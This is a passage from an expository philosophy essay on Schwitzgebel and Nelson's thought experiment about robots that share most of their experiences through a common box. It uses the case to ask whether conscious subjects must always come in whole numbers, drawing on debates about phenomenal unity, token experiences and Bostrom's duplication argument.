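# Can a Small Change in Experience Turn Many Minds into One?

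## The robots, the shared box and the switch

A conscious subject, or mind, is whatever has experiences, such as feeling a toothache or hearing a tune. People usually count one subject per body, so the total is a whole number. Since at least the 1970s, philosophers of mind have asked whether subjects must always be countable in this way. They have considered patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, conjoined twins with overlapping brains, and imaginary machines. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes two imaginary robots that share most of their minds, then adds a switch that removes the few experiences each robot has alone. Eric Schwitzgebel teaches philosophy at the University of California, Riverside, and Sophie Nelson was an undergraduate at Oberlin College when they wrote the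 paper.

Robots A and B each have some processors in their own bodies, but most of the thinking of both happens in a box that hovers between them, linked to the two bodies by fast cables or by radio. A's own processors give rise to one experience, α, and B's to another, ε. The box gives rise to three more, β, γ and δ. A experiences α, β, γ and δ, and B experiences β, γ, δ and ε. The Greek letters stand for what the experiences are like. For illustration, let α be a faint circle at the left edge of A's vision, β the sound of a bell, γ a feeling of warmth, δ a memory of a street, and ε a faint square at the right edge of B's vision.

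Flipping the switch turns off the processes in A's body that give rise to α and those in B's body that give rise to ε. The box keeps running as before. A and B now both experience the bell, the warmth and the street, and what it is like to be A matches what it is like to be B in every respect. Most people would probably count two subjects before the flip, and the puzzle is how many there are afterward.

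### What there is to count

Philosophers call a feature of experience phenomenal when it concerns what the experience is like for whoever has it. How the bell sounds to A is a phenomenal fact, unlike the bell's loudness in decibels, which is a fact about the air. Everything we count in the robot case is phenomenal, and to count it we need to know when two experiences are the same experience.

"Same" has two senses here. In *Types and Tokens*, the philosopher David Liebesman separates them with a note left for a daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count kinds of word, and four if we count individual inscriptions. A kind is a type, and each instance of it is a token. Mental states divide in the same way. Pain is a type, which millions of people can have at once, and the pain in your left knee this morning is a token. When two people at a concert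 hear the same chord, their experiences may be of one type, but there are two tokens, one in each listener. The robots' case is much less clear. A and B certainly have bell experiences of the same type, but the description of the case leaves open whether they share one token or each have their own.

The case also depends on phenomenal unity, or co-consciousness, which is a relation between experiences. At a concert you hear the music, taste your beer and see the band, all together. Your friend in the next seat has three similar experiences together, but nobody has your taste of beer together with your friend's view of the band. Phenomenal unity holds among your three experiences but not between yours and your friend's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, last revised 2025) says that two of a subject's conscious states are phenomenally unified if there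 is something it is like for that subject to have both at once. The entry distinguishes this from access unity, which holds when the same systems (for speech or reasoning, say) can draw on the contents of both states. A wiring diagram of the robots would settle much about access, including which robot could report the circle and which the square. Whether A experiences the circle and the bell together is a further question, at least for anyone who thinks that facts about experience are more than facts about reporting.

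Everything a subject experiences at one moment is its field of experience. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025), a follow-up to the robot paper, defines a subject by its field. In its example, the narrator of Proust's novel feels warm tea in his mouth, tastes a madeleine and remembers his days in Combray, all at one moment. These three experiences are unified with one another and with nothing else, so there is one subject, which is the bundle of the three. The bundle has to be maximal, meaning that no further experience is unified with everything in it.

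Under this requirement, A's bell, the warmth and the street are only part of a subject, because A has the circle together with all three. The bundle of circle, bell, warmth and street is complete, so it is a subject. B's square can't be added to it, because although the square may be unified with the bell, nobody has the square together with the circle. Once somebody has flipped the switch, the circle and the square are gone. Nothing is then left to add to the bell, the warmth and the street, so that smaller bundle is complete and is now a subject.

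In this narrow sense, a subject need not be a person, a body or a self. It exists at a moment, and a person's life may contain a long series of them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson chose this sense because they want to show that subjects need not come in whole numbers, which they think is easy to believe of bodies, or of persons who change over many years, but hardest to believe of experience itself. If whole-number counting fails for bundles of experience, they expect it to fail for most other things people have called subjects.

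Most philosophers have taken phenomenal unity to be transitive, meaning that if one experience is unified with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is unified with the third. "Taller than" is transitive in this sense, but "next-door neighbour of" is not, because your neighbour's neighbour may live two doors down from you. In the robots' case, the circle is unified with the bell in A, and the bell is unified with the square in B. If there is only one token of the bell, transitivity implies that somebody experiences the circle and the square together, but by stipulation nobody does. So either the bell has two tokens, or unity is not always transitive and there can be what philosophers call partial unity, in which one experience is unified with two others that are not unified with each other.

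### What the case takes for granted

Schwitzgebel and Nelson openly make the large assumption that robots could have experiences. They assume that computers could have thought and consciousness broadly like those of humans, and that functional and informational processes are what matter to consciousness. On this view, a mind depends on how its parts affect one another and what information they pass along, whatever the parts are made of. Schwitzgebel's *Mostly Overlapping Minds* (2023), a blog post that presents the box case on its own, describes these views as common among consciousness researchers but not universal.

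Someone who thinks that only living brains can be conscious can still consider the puzzle. The box case derives from a larger robot system, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest giving the robots in that system modified organic brains with computer interfaces. A commenter on the blog post described a biological version of the box itself, with a main brain joined to two smaller ones. The puzzle depends on one set of processes serving two otherwise separate sets, and living tissue could presumably be arranged that way too.

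Schwitzgebel and Nelson also assume that distance is unimportant. On their approach, a gap of a few metres, which a signal crosses with no meaningful delay, matters no more than the gap between two regions of one brain. They set aside what they call the Body View, on which there are as many persons as bodies, however the bodies are connected. They do so without much argument, because they are interested in persons as thinking things.

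The link between the box and the bodies, by contrast, matters a great deal. If it were slow and carried only brief messages that each robot had to interpret, the box would look like a third party. A would no more have the box's experiences than you have the experiences of someone who describes a sunset to you. There would be two small minds and perhaps a large one, with no overlap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson rule this out by stipulating that the box is as tightly integrated with each robot's body, and with the rest of its mind, as the parts of an ordinary unified mind are with each other. A and B each hear the bell in as full a sense as you hear a bell, even though the processing happens outside their bodies. The difficulty is that neither robot has a better claim to that experience than the other.

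Schwitzgebel and Nelson also stipulate that some processing in each body is not shared with the other robot. The circle has to be integrated with what goes on in the box, or A would not experience it together with the bell, but it must not pass through the box to B, or B would experience it too.

### Two hundred robots and a prankster

Each robot has three shared experiences and one private experience, so it loses a quarter of its experience when the switch turns off the circle and the square. A defender of ordinary counting might reply that this is not a small change, so Schwitzgebel and Nelson enlarge the case. In the larger version, 200 robots are connected to the box, which gives rise to 999,999 experiences, and each robot has exactly one experience of its own. These private experiences are as slight as possible. One robot experiences a barely noticeable circle in its left visual periphery,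 another a barely noticeable square in its right periphery, and so on.

Each robot now has a million experiences, and the switch removes one of them. A robot that was thinking hard about something else might well not notice. Now a prankster flips the switch quickly back and forth. If removing the private experiences turns many subjects into one, and restoring them reverses this, then each flip changes the number of subjects from 200 to one or back again, while hardly anything changes in what anyone experiences.

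The figure of 999,999 is best read as a vivid way of saying "almost everything". Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt, in their 2025 paper, that there is one right way to divide a field of experience into separate experiences. For example, the view of a tree could count as one experience or as one for each branch. Some philosophers hold that a unified consciousness is a single experience with complicated content and no smaller experiences as parts, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to William James. On this view, each robot would have one enormous experience, and the 200 experiences would agree in almost all of their content. The puzzle would remain, because the switch would still remove the last difference between them.

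### Where the case comes from

The robots are adapted from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013). Its narrator was once a starship, an artificial intelligence whose parts included the ship's computers and many human bodies. The bodies, called ancillaries, came from prisoners of war. According to a review in the magazine Strange Horizons, the ship's masters wiped the prisoners' minds and surgically inserted the ship's own. Her ancillaries are therefore closer to the brain-tissue version than to the robots.

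Schwitzgebel used this picture years before the box appeared. In a blog post, *Possible Architectures of Group Minds* (2016), he imagined twenty groups of ten humanoids on a planet's surface, in contact through a ship in orbit. Ten of them fly around an aeroplane and look at it from ten sides. If the ship does all the processing, it may form one fully three-dimensional percept of the plane. If each humanoid does its own, there may be ten percepts, each from a single angle. Schwitzgebel asked how many streams of experience such a group would have and left several answers open: 201 (one for each humanoid and one for the group), a single stream, or 200 streams that are only partly independent.

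The 2023 paper replaces the humanoids with robots and the ship with a computer called Aleph. Ten platoons of twenty robots move about the planet, in constant contact with Aleph overhead. At one extreme, Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay what their cameras and microphones pick up, so there is one mind with many sense organs. At the other, the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, so there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and communicate only through signals that carry little information, there are 201.

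Most of the paper concerns arrangements in the middle, where both the robots and Aleph do some of the thinking and the links are fast and direct. For example, sixteen robots in a platoon might judge a field of flowers to be 50% blue, while the other four judge it to be 70% blue. Aleph might adopt the majority's figure or the weighted average, 54%, and send it back to the robots. The four dissenting robots might then give up their own figure or settle on something in between. Action can work in a similar way. If a robot plans to pick one flower and Aleph plans for it to pick another, each plan might have a certain strength, and the stronger one would win, wherever it began. There may well be no definite answer to whether this is one mind making a decision or a group reaching agreement, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that for some degrees of connection there is none. Their main argument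 starts with 201 separate minds and adds connections one at a time until there is plainly a single mind. It would be surprising if any one of those connections changed the number of minds.

The box case is a reply to an opponent who is prepared to say that one of them did. Schwitzgebel was still the paper's only author when he announced a draft on 8 June 2023, in *New Paper in Draft* (2023). That draft already contained the Leckie-style system and an attack on this opponent. Nelson, whom he had met when he gave talks in Ohio the previous autumn, sent him ideas about it, and he invited her to become a co-author. *Mostly Overlapping Minds*, which he posted on 30 June, credits her with suggesting the box case. The finished paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, in an issue built around an article by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish on the forms introspection might take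 in minds unlike ours. That explains the word "introspection" in the title. The paper bears on introspection because, if nobody can say whether Aleph and a robot are one mind or two, nobody can say whether Aleph is introspecting or conversing when it asks the robot a question.

Aleph's story, in the gradual argument, varies the wiring and raises the question of when the number of minds changes. In the box case, the switch changes only what the robots experience, while the connections between box and bodies stay the same.

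### Discrete phenomenal realism

Schwitzgebel and Nelson call their opponent's position discrete phenomenal realism. "Realism" here means that phenomenal consciousness exists, which illusionists deny. "Discrete" means that the number of subjects in any system is always a determinate whole number, however gradually the underlying machinery changes. A dualist, who takes phenomenal facts to be something over and above the physical facts, can hold this position, and so can a physicalist who thinks phenomenal facts are themselves physical.

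In another blog post, *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024), Schwitzgebel states the counting half of the position with an exception for trivial cases. If someone is halfway through a doorway, it may be unclear whether they are in the room, and therefore how many subjects the room contains. A discrete phenomenal realist can accept this fact about the doorway, but denies that the number could be unclear or fractional because of the subjects themselves.

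The position is appealing partly because the alternative is so hard to imagine. Schwitzgebel, who rejects the position, illustrates this in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* (2026). In his example, your visual field shrinks and loses detail until only a grey dot remains, and then the dot disappears. The dot was definitely an experience, however slight, and after it disappeared you definitely had no visual experience. There seems to be no stage at which the dot is half experienced. Michael Antony, Philip Goff and Jonathan Simon, all of whom Schwitzgebel and Nelson cite, have similarly argued that being conscious has no borderline cases. If so, there either is or isn't something it is like to be each candidate (robot A, robot B, the whole system), and the number of conscious candidates must be a whole number.

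The position also fits ordinary cases very well. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine twelve experiences that fall into three groups of four. The four experiences in each group occur together with one another and with no others, and each group has one subject, who can introspect only those four. Whether one counts the introspecting subjects or the groups of experiences that occur together, the answer is three. People at a concert appear to be arranged like this, and so, as far as anyone can tell, do most vertebrates. Schwitzgebel suspects that the arrangement is an accident of vertebrate biology, while the discrete phenomenal realist thinks it is part of the nature of consciousness.

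The claim covers every possible system, so one possible system that broke the rule would refute it. The robots can therefore count against the claim even though nobody has built them. They challenge the idea that every experience belongs to exactly one cluster. This is true of three separate groups of four, but the bell that A and B hear seems to belong to two clusters.

### The choices

At the first fork, Schwitzgebel and Nelson see three ways a discrete phenomenal realist could interpret the box, each with a drawback.

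- Impossibility: no such system could exist. They see no reason why it could not, and put this option aside until someone supplies one.
- Sharing: there are two minds, and they have the very same token experiences of bell, warmth and street. Unity is then no longer transitive, contrary to the standard view.
- Similarity: there are two minds, and each has its own tokens of bell, warmth and street, exactly like the other's. The box's processes then produce every experience twice, when the same processes would presumably have produced it once had only A been connected.

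Sharing and Similarity both begin with as many subjects as robots, which is 200 in the large case. In that case, the two options differ greatly in the number of experiences. Under Sharing, there are 999,999 common token experiences and 200 private ones, or 1,000,199 in total. Under Similarity, each robot has a million token experiences of its own, or 200 million in total.

Under each of these two options, flipping the switch either reduces the many subjects to one ("collapse" for short) or leaves all of them in existence. The table shows what happens to the 200 robots in each of the four resulting cases and gives the drawback that Schwitzgebel and Nelson associate with each.

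| Branch | Subjects before and after the flip | Token experiences before and after the flip | Cost, according to Schwitzgebel and Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with collapse | 200, then 1 | 1,000,199, then 999,999 | A relatively small change in experience radically alters the number of minds. |
| Sharing without collapse | 200, then 200 | 1,000,199, then 999,999 | Many minds have the very same experiences from the very same processors, so that they differ metaphysically without differing in anything they experience. |
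| Similarity with collapse | 200, then 1 | 200,000,000, then 999,999 | A relatively small change in experience radically alters the number of minds, and experiences that were distinct somehow become one and the same. |
| Similarity without collapse | 200, then 200 | 200,000,000, then 199,999,800 | One set of processors gives rise to many sets of exactly similar experiences, which multiplies experiences extravagantly. |

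Schwitzgebel and Nelson object to the demand for a whole number of minds that leads to the branches, so they do not choose among them. They suspect that the robots and the box may have no determinate number of minds, even before anyone touches the switch.

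## One set of shared experiences, or a copy for each robot

Whether the switch turns many subjects into one depends partly on what the robots have in common before anyone touches it. On Sharing, A and B have a single token of the bell, which can simply carry on after the flip. On Similarity, each robot has its own token, and a collapse would have to turn two tokens into one. The choice arises because four claims about the robots conflict:

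1. The box gives rise to only one token of the bell.
2. The circle is unified with a token of the bell (in A), and the square is unified with a token of the bell (in B).
3. Unity is transitive.
4. The circle and the square are not unified with each other.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that a single bell is unified with both the circle and the square. Claim 3 then implies that the circle and the square are unified with each other, which contradicts claim 4.

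Sharing means rejecting claim 3. Similarity means rejecting claim 1 and holding that there are two bell experiences, β1 and β2, instead of one. The circle is unified with β1 and the square with β2, but nothing is unified with both, so transitivity no longer links the circle to the square. Keeping claims 1, 3 and 4 requires rejecting claim 2 and holding that no box could serve both robots in this way, which is the Impossibility option. In the larger case, a single bell experience would be unified with 200 private experiences, and transitivity would unify all 19,900 pairs of them, although nobody has any such pair together.

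One could also reject claim 4. The commenter chinaphil, responding to *Mostly Overlapping Minds*, compares the robots to a person who feels an object with the left hand and then with the right. If the box contains a single stream of events, chinaphil sees no basis for counting more than one mind. That mind would experience the circle and the square together, even though neither body could report both. This view is at least coherent, since phenomenal unity is not the same as access unity. But it changes the example, because Schwitzgebel and Nelson stipulate that each robot keeps one experience to itself.

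The conflict also lasts only as long as the private experiences do. After the flip, the experiences of the circle and the square are gone, and a single token of the bell experience is compatible with transitivity. So transitivity is a reason to posit two tokens of the bell experience before the flip, but not after.

### One bell in two minds

Sharing is only as plausible as the case against transitivity, and transitivity is hard to doubt. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, traces its appeal to a picture of experience as a space laid out before the mind's eye. Just as a line can join any two points on a plane, any two experiences in the space seem bound to stand in some felt relation. If the circle and the bell are in the space, and the bell and the square are in it, then all three are. Salisbury thinks this picture is misleading because it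 comes from introspection, which gives us a biased sample of what goes on in consciousness.

*The Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness* (Masrour 2020) gives a more developed reason for accepting transitivity, explaining unity by chains of experienced relations. In Masrour's example, he hears an ice cream truck's tune as coming from the truck he sees, so an experienced spatial relation connects the sound to the sight. He also feels nostalgia, which he experiences as caused by the tune and not by the sight of the truck. The nostalgia and the sight are still unified, because a chain connects them through the tune. Now suppose that A hears the bell to the right of the circle, while B hears it to the left of the square. If there is one bell, a chain connects the circle to the square, so on Masrour's account they are unified. To keep the account, one would have to posit two bells or reject the case.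 Anyone who finds the one-bell case possible has a counterexample to it.

The philosophers who gave up transitivity mostly did so because of patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, explains that he began to doubt it when he tried to imagine staying conscious while somebody cut the fibres in his brain one at a time. If he started with one consciousness and finished with two, he needed a way to understand the stages between. He suggested that relations of co-consciousness are lost one after another. Partway through, an experience on the left might still be co-conscious with a third experience, and the third with an experience on the right, even though the left and right experiences were no longer co-conscious with each other.

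Lockwood calls a consciousness strongly unified if all its experiences are co-conscious with each other. It is weakly unified if a chain of experiences, each co-conscious with the next, connects any two of them. Under Sharing, the robots and the box fit the second definition but not the first, because the circle and the square are connected only through other experiences. In a 1989 book that Salisbury quotes, Lockwood had also defined a phenomenal perspective as a set of experiences that are all co-conscious with each other, and allowed perspectives to overlap. Here the circle belongs to one perspective and the square to another, and both perspectives include the bell, warmth and street.

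Many philosophers complain that nobody can imagine partial unity. Tim Bayne, whose 2010 book on the unity of consciousness Salisbury discusses at length, turns the complaint into an argument. If partial unity were possible, there would be something it is like to be a partially unified subject, and we could project ourselves into that perspective. We can't, so partial unity is impossible. Bayne rejects this argument because we can probably project ourselves into only a very small part of the range of possible experience. But he still finds partial unity suspect. He calls something strongly inconceivable if you seem to see that it is impossible, and weakly inconceivable if you merely fail to see that it is possible. Bayne thinks partial unity is only weakly inconceivable, but that this is enough to make it suspect, because the very idea of a phenomenal perspective seems to exclude this kind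 of fragmentation.

This objection is hard to apply to the robots. Lockwood answered it in 1989 by saying that we can imagine a partially unified consciousness in two steps, one perspective at a time. Elizabeth Schechter, who defended the coherence of partial unity in 2014 and later wrote a book arguing that split-brain patients have two minds, makes the same point and adds that the rival view, with two separate streams, also takes two acts of imagination. Both steps are easy with the robots. You imagine a faint circle, a bell, warmth and a street, and then a bell, warmth, a street and a faint square. Each perspective is as unified as your own. But you cannot imagine from the inside that the two perspectives share a single experience of the bell.

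But you could not imagine from the inside that they were different bells, either. As Lockwood points out, nothing available to consciousness settles whether a thought that figures in two combinations is one thought or two copies with the same content. He compares the one-thought reading to a Scrabble tile that belongs to two words at once. If one player could see only the word across and another only the word down, neither could tell whether their letters were on one tile or two. Imagination therefore gives no reason to prefer Similarity to Sharing. Lockwood later admitted that he was not wholly persuaded that weak unity makes sense, and that he had no clear conception of what it would be like, unless it was like being "my own absent-minded self, only more so". But his difficulty was with imagining a single subject whose consciousness is partly divided, and a defender of Sharing who counts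 each perspective as a subject does not need to imagine one.

Another worry is that an experience can belong to only one subject. Barry Dainton, whom philosophers often cite as a leading defender of transitivity, has called this principle plausible. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, argues that it confuses two ideas. Subjects are distinct if they are not identical, and discrete if they also have no part in common. You and your neighbour are discrete, but conjoined twins who share a liver are only distinct. When the twins drink, each of them metabolises alcohol, but there is only one process of metabolising. Roelofs also imagines a person whose head, torso and limbs each weigh ten kilograms. The person weighs sixty kilograms, and so do the six parts together, but the scale does not read 120, because the weight of the whole is nothing over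 and above the weight of the parts.

Roelofs concludes that overlapping subjects can share a token experience, though discrete subjects may be unable to. A weaker form of privacy still holds, since only those directly involved in an experience can know it directly, even if there is more than one of them. If the box is part of both A and B, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson intend, the robots are distinct but overlap, and the bell is like the metabolising in the shared liver. This seems to me the best support for Sharing, since it makes the single bell an instance of something familiar.

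### When two experiences are one token

The dispute about the bell rests on a disagreement over what makes a token experience the one it is. According to Salisbury, Bayne holds that this depends on the experience's subject, its time and what it is like. If A and B are two subjects, there are then two experiences of the bell, whatever happens in the box. Schechter holds that some physical or functional property of an experience's vehicle is essential to it. A vehicle is whatever carries a content, as ink carries a sentence. If there is one process in the box, that suggests there is one vehicle and therefore one experience of the bell.

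Bayne's rule is not much help if a subject is a bundle of experiences, as it is for Schwitzgebel and Nelson. We would need to count the token experiences to count the bundles, but the rule requires us to count the subjects, which are the bundles, before we can count the tokens. Before the flip, we can at least tell from the circle and the square that there are two bundles. After it, there could be two subjects with one bell experience each or one subject with a single bell experience, and Bayne's rule is compatible with either.

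Schechter needs a way to count vehicles. In *Counting Minds and Mental States*, Jonathan Vogel replies to her 2014 defence of partial unity and finds three rules in it. The rules concern conscious control systems, roughly those that use conscious contents to guide speech and action.

- A content that is available to all of an organism's conscious control systems has a single vehicle.
- A content has as many vehicles as there are "functional sets" of control systems with access to it.
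- Control systems form a functional set if they have access to most or all of the same contents.

Vogel imagines an organism with two control systems, one in each hemisphere. One system has access to the contents P, Q, R and S, and the other to S, T, U and V. Both have access to S, so by one rule S should have a single vehicle. But each system has only one of its four contents in common with the other, far short of "most", so they form two functional sets, and by the other rule S should have two vehicles, which contradicts the first.

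Schechter's rules agree about the robots. A and B have three-quarters of their contents in common, and in the larger case the proportion is 999,999 in a million, so their control systems form one functional set and the bell has one vehicle. If we treat the whole arrangement as one organism, the rule about organisms gives the same result. But the word "most" creates a problem. Suppose engineers start with 200 robots that have only the bell in common and then move their other experiences into the box one at a time. At some point, moving a single experience, such as a smell, would mean that the robots had most of their contents in common, and 200 experiences of the bell would become one. Schechter's rules would then produce a jump in the number of tokens, much like the jump in the number of subjects that makes the switch puzzling.

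Vogel also considers Schechter's simpler rule that an animal never has two experiences with the same content at the same moment. He thinks this comes close to stipulating that she is right, and his counterexample is the pushmi-pullyu from the Doctor Dolittle stories, which has a head at each end. When a lion roars, both heads hear it, so the animal surely has two experiences of the roar. One could make an exception for animals with two separate brains. But Vogel then imagines that the two brains share a part that makes no difference to conscious experience, and there still seem to be two experiences. To know where the exceptions stop, we would need a neural or functional test for counting token experiences, and once we had one, we would no longer need the ban on duplicates.

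The pushmi-pullyu does not show that the robots have two experiences of the bell, because the part they share determines almost all of their experience. Vogel's demand for a test is still fair, and it applies equally to anyone who says there are two.

He also distrusts Lockwood's use of chains to define a stream of consciousness. A long enough chain could place two almost unrelated experiences in one stream. If we allow at most three links, a further experience might lengthen a chain to four. The stream would then have to break in two, with some experience duplicated at the break, and nothing would determine where the break came. The robots avoid this problem because the private experiences around the box are never more than two links apart. It would return if the robots stood in a long row and each shared a few experiences only with its neighbours.

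### Copied brains and a sliced computer

A 2006 paper by Nick Bostrom might seem to support Similarity. In it, he asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. He argues for two and calls this thesis Duplication. The alternative, Unification, is that there is one experience with two physical bases.

One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid making the copy. He finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere by chance. Under Unification, nothing we did could then add to the pain or pleasure in the world.

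In such a universe, some observers correctly measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, and a few freak observers get 3.1. We can trust our reading because correct readings are far more common. Unification would also remove this reason for trust, because it would allow only one experience of each exact kind, however many observers had it. Experiences of the wrong reading would then be as frequent as experiences of the right one. Bostrom adds that it would be odd if your brain stopped producing experience at 10:34 tonight merely because it had entered a state that some brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

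These arguments concern two brains, each running its own process, whereas the robots share one box. Connecting B's body to a box that is already producing pain starts no second pain-producing process, so it is not absurd to deny that there is a second pain. If it seems that B is suffering now and was not before, that is a reason to count another sufferer, not another pain, and Bostrom explicitly leaves open that two persons might literally share one experience. The argument from evidence requires separate measurements to yield separate experiences, which is compatible with Sharing. An oddity like that of the distant galaxy counts against Similarity, because the number of bell experiences would depend on how many bodies were plugged into the box, even though the processing that gives rise to them did not change.

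Bostrom's account of when a second experience appears supports the same conclusion. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wire and draws an imaginary plane along the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, and finally pulls the two halves apart. He says the experience is duplicated when the insulation goes in. Before that, if the upper half of a wire were blocked, current would flow around the block through the lower half. Once the insulation is in place, each half would keep working whatever happened to the other.

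According to Bostrom, extra circuitry produces a second experience only if it is insulated from the original and there is enough of it to generate experience if it existed alone. If an engineer doubles every component but lets the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair, there is no second experience, because no single component does enough to produce one. The box contains no second circuit, so by this test it produces one experience of the bell.

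A more recent version of the thought experiment replaces the copper with water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In one kind of logic gate, two streams that arrive together collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a stream that arrives alone shoots past the cup into a drain. With enough gates, the machine can run any program an ordinary computer can. Pressing a button slides a thin rigid sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, dividing each stream lengthwise. There are now two computers running the same program side by side, with no more water than before. Food colouring poured into one half never reaches the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet, and the halves merge.

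The button doubles the number of conscious states if we count them by token, but if we count by type there is one throughout, because both halves carry out the same computation. Counting by type also rules out Similarity, since two bells that are exactly alike would be one bell.

The button changes which processes are independent of which without changing the character of the experience, while the prankster's switch very slightly changes what the robots experience without changing the box's processes. We can combine the two devices. Suppose the robots' box runs on water and has its own sheet, with A connected to one half and B to the other. With the sheet in place, anyone who counts by token should agree that there are two bells, because an engineer could alter A's without altering B's. Removing the sheet gives us the original case, where whatever an engineer does to the bell in one robot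 happens to the bell in the other. A defender of Similarity has to say that there are two bells either way.

This view has some merit, because the bell that A hears arguably depends on the box together with A's body, and the bell that B hears depends on the box together with B's body, and these are two systems. But the shared liver weakens the argument. Each twin's body is also a complete system that includes the liver, and nobody concludes that the liver is doing its work twice. Sharing fits the machinery better than Similarity does, and the main reason to prefer Similarity is the wish to keep transitivity.

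### Wholes with no common part

Schwitzgebel and Nelson are probably right to set Impossibility aside as far as hardware goes, given their assumptions about consciousness. But an opponent can grant that engineers could build the machine and still deny that it would have the experiences described. The description treats the bell, the warmth and the street as separate items that could be in two minds at once, and perhaps experience can't be divided that way.

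Shane Wagoner made a suggestion of this kind in a comment on *Mostly Overlapping Minds*. He thinks the discrete phenomenal realist should say that what a subject experiences is essentially one unified representation. The box and A's private processes together produce one such representation, and the box and B's produce another. If B's private processes stop, A still has a complete experience, and if A's stop, B still has one. If the box stops, both robots lose their experiences. On this view, the robots share machinery but don't share any experience, and Wagoner asks what the problem with that is.

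William James's view that a unified field is a single experience would support him. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that Michael Tye and John Searle also hold this view. Roelofs explains that on Tye's account unity is identity, so "the experience of the circle" and "the experience of the bell" are two descriptions of one experience, just as "the tallest woman in the room" and "the doctor" can describe one person.

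This makes the argument from transitivity much harder to resist, because identity is always transitive, even if unity may sometimes not be. If A's circle is the same experience as A's bell, A's bell the same as B's bell, and B's bell the same as B's square, then A's circle is the same experience as B's square. That is plainly false, so A's bell and B's bell are different experiences. This rules out Sharing. It also means that Similarity is misdescribed, because there are no tokens β1 and β2 to be exactly alike, only two large experiences that are alike in most respects.

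Masrour resists the idea that unified experiences must add up to a single larger one. He observes that mountains can form a range, which is not itself a mountain. He prefers to count one experience for each object a person experiences, so experiencing a pain and a cup of tea counts as two experiences, but he doesn't argue for this way of counting. If counting experiences is partly a matter of convention, the one-experience view cannot by itself show that the robots have nothing in common. Instead of counting experiences, we could ask whether the robots share a part or aspect of experience.

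Holism is a reply to that question. A holist can allow that a field of experience has parts, but thinks that the character of each part depends on the others. Visual illusions are the clearest examples. Three black discs, each with a wedge missing, can be arranged to look like discs behind a white triangle, but any one of them alone looks like a disc with a wedge missing. Some philosophers think that all unified experiences affect one another in this way. Roelofs reports a further argument from Dainton, that being experienced together with the circle is itself part of what the experience of the bell is like, even if the circle doesn't make the bell sound any different.

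Pierfrancesco Basile used holism in 2010 to argue that minds with different experiences cannot share any. Applied to the robots, his argument is that the character of the bell experience depends partly on the circle in A and partly on the square in B, so the two bell experiences differ in character. An experience cannot differ from itself in character, because what it is like is essential to it. Therefore the bell experience in A is not the one in B. If he is right, the two are not even of exactly the same type, and no engineering could produce the case as Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe it.

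Roelofs finds a gap in the argument. Under holism, the character of the bell experience depends on which experiences are unified with it, not on which experiences its subject has. If there is one bell experience, unified with both the circle and the square, then both contribute to its character, and A and B each hear the bell with that same character, even though A has some of the experiences unified with it and B has others.

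The reply works logically, but it has a strange consequence for the robots. A's experience of the bell would be affected by a square that A does not see, and in the larger case, each robot's experience of the bell would be affected by 199 experiences belonging to other robots. Roelofs compares this to seeing the front of a coffee cup. You are aware that the cup has a back that you are not seeing, and A might similarly be aware that there was more to the bell than A was experiencing. But Roelofs thinks that such awareness would require information to flow from one subject to the other, and B's private processing is not supposed to reach A. So a defender of Sharing who accepts holism has to let a little of each private experience reach the other robots through the box. It is simpler to deny that a barely noticeable circle affects the sound of a bell at all, and then to dispute Dainton's claim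 that being experienced together is part of what each experience is like.

According to holism, there are 200 large experiences with no common part before the flip. When the private shapes vanish, all 200 end and something else takes their place. None of the old tokens survive, so none have to merge, whereas tokens do have to merge in the version of Similarity that ends in collapse. On the one-experience view, the fading of an itch also replaces a person's whole experience with a new one that is almost exactly like it.

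Holism does not determine how many new experiences there are. Basile's argument rules out sharing only between subjects whose total experiences differ, and after the flip the robots' total experiences are identical. Wagoner considers what happens when one robot's private processes stop while the other's continue, but the switch stops both at once. Only the box then produces experience, and it might produce one whole or 200. If it produces one, the flip has still removed 199 minds, though an anonymous commenter replying to Wagoner thought it might be possible to accept this.

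## Five rules for counting subjects, applied before and after the switch

Even if we knew how many bell experiences the box gives rise to, we would still need a rule for assigning them to subjects. Normally nobody has to choose a rule, because any sensible one gives 200 subjects for 200 people at a concert. But these rules give different counts for the robots.

A rule for counting subjects can be useful before we know what subjects are. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, ask how anyone could find out whether an octopus contains several subjects, and point out that a method of counting only has to be reliable. Even if counting animals always gave the right number of subjects, it would not follow that subjects are animals. Here are five rules to try on the 200 robots.

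1. **Bundle rule.** A subject is a set of experiences that are all had together and to which no further experience can be added. This is the definition that Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) use.
2. **Chain rule.** Two experiences belong to one subject if they are unified, or if a series of experiences, each unified with the next, connects them.
3. **Body rule.** There is one subject for each body.
4. **Capacity rule.** A subject is a set of capacities for experience that can all contribute to one unified experience, whether or not they are active. No further capacity can be added to the set.
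5. **Type rule.** There is one subject for each type of total field, where a total field is everything a robot experiences at one moment. Robots whose total fields are exactly alike count once.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not apply these rules side by side, but the results follow from their description of the case. The last column assumes that copies distinct before the flip stay distinct after it.

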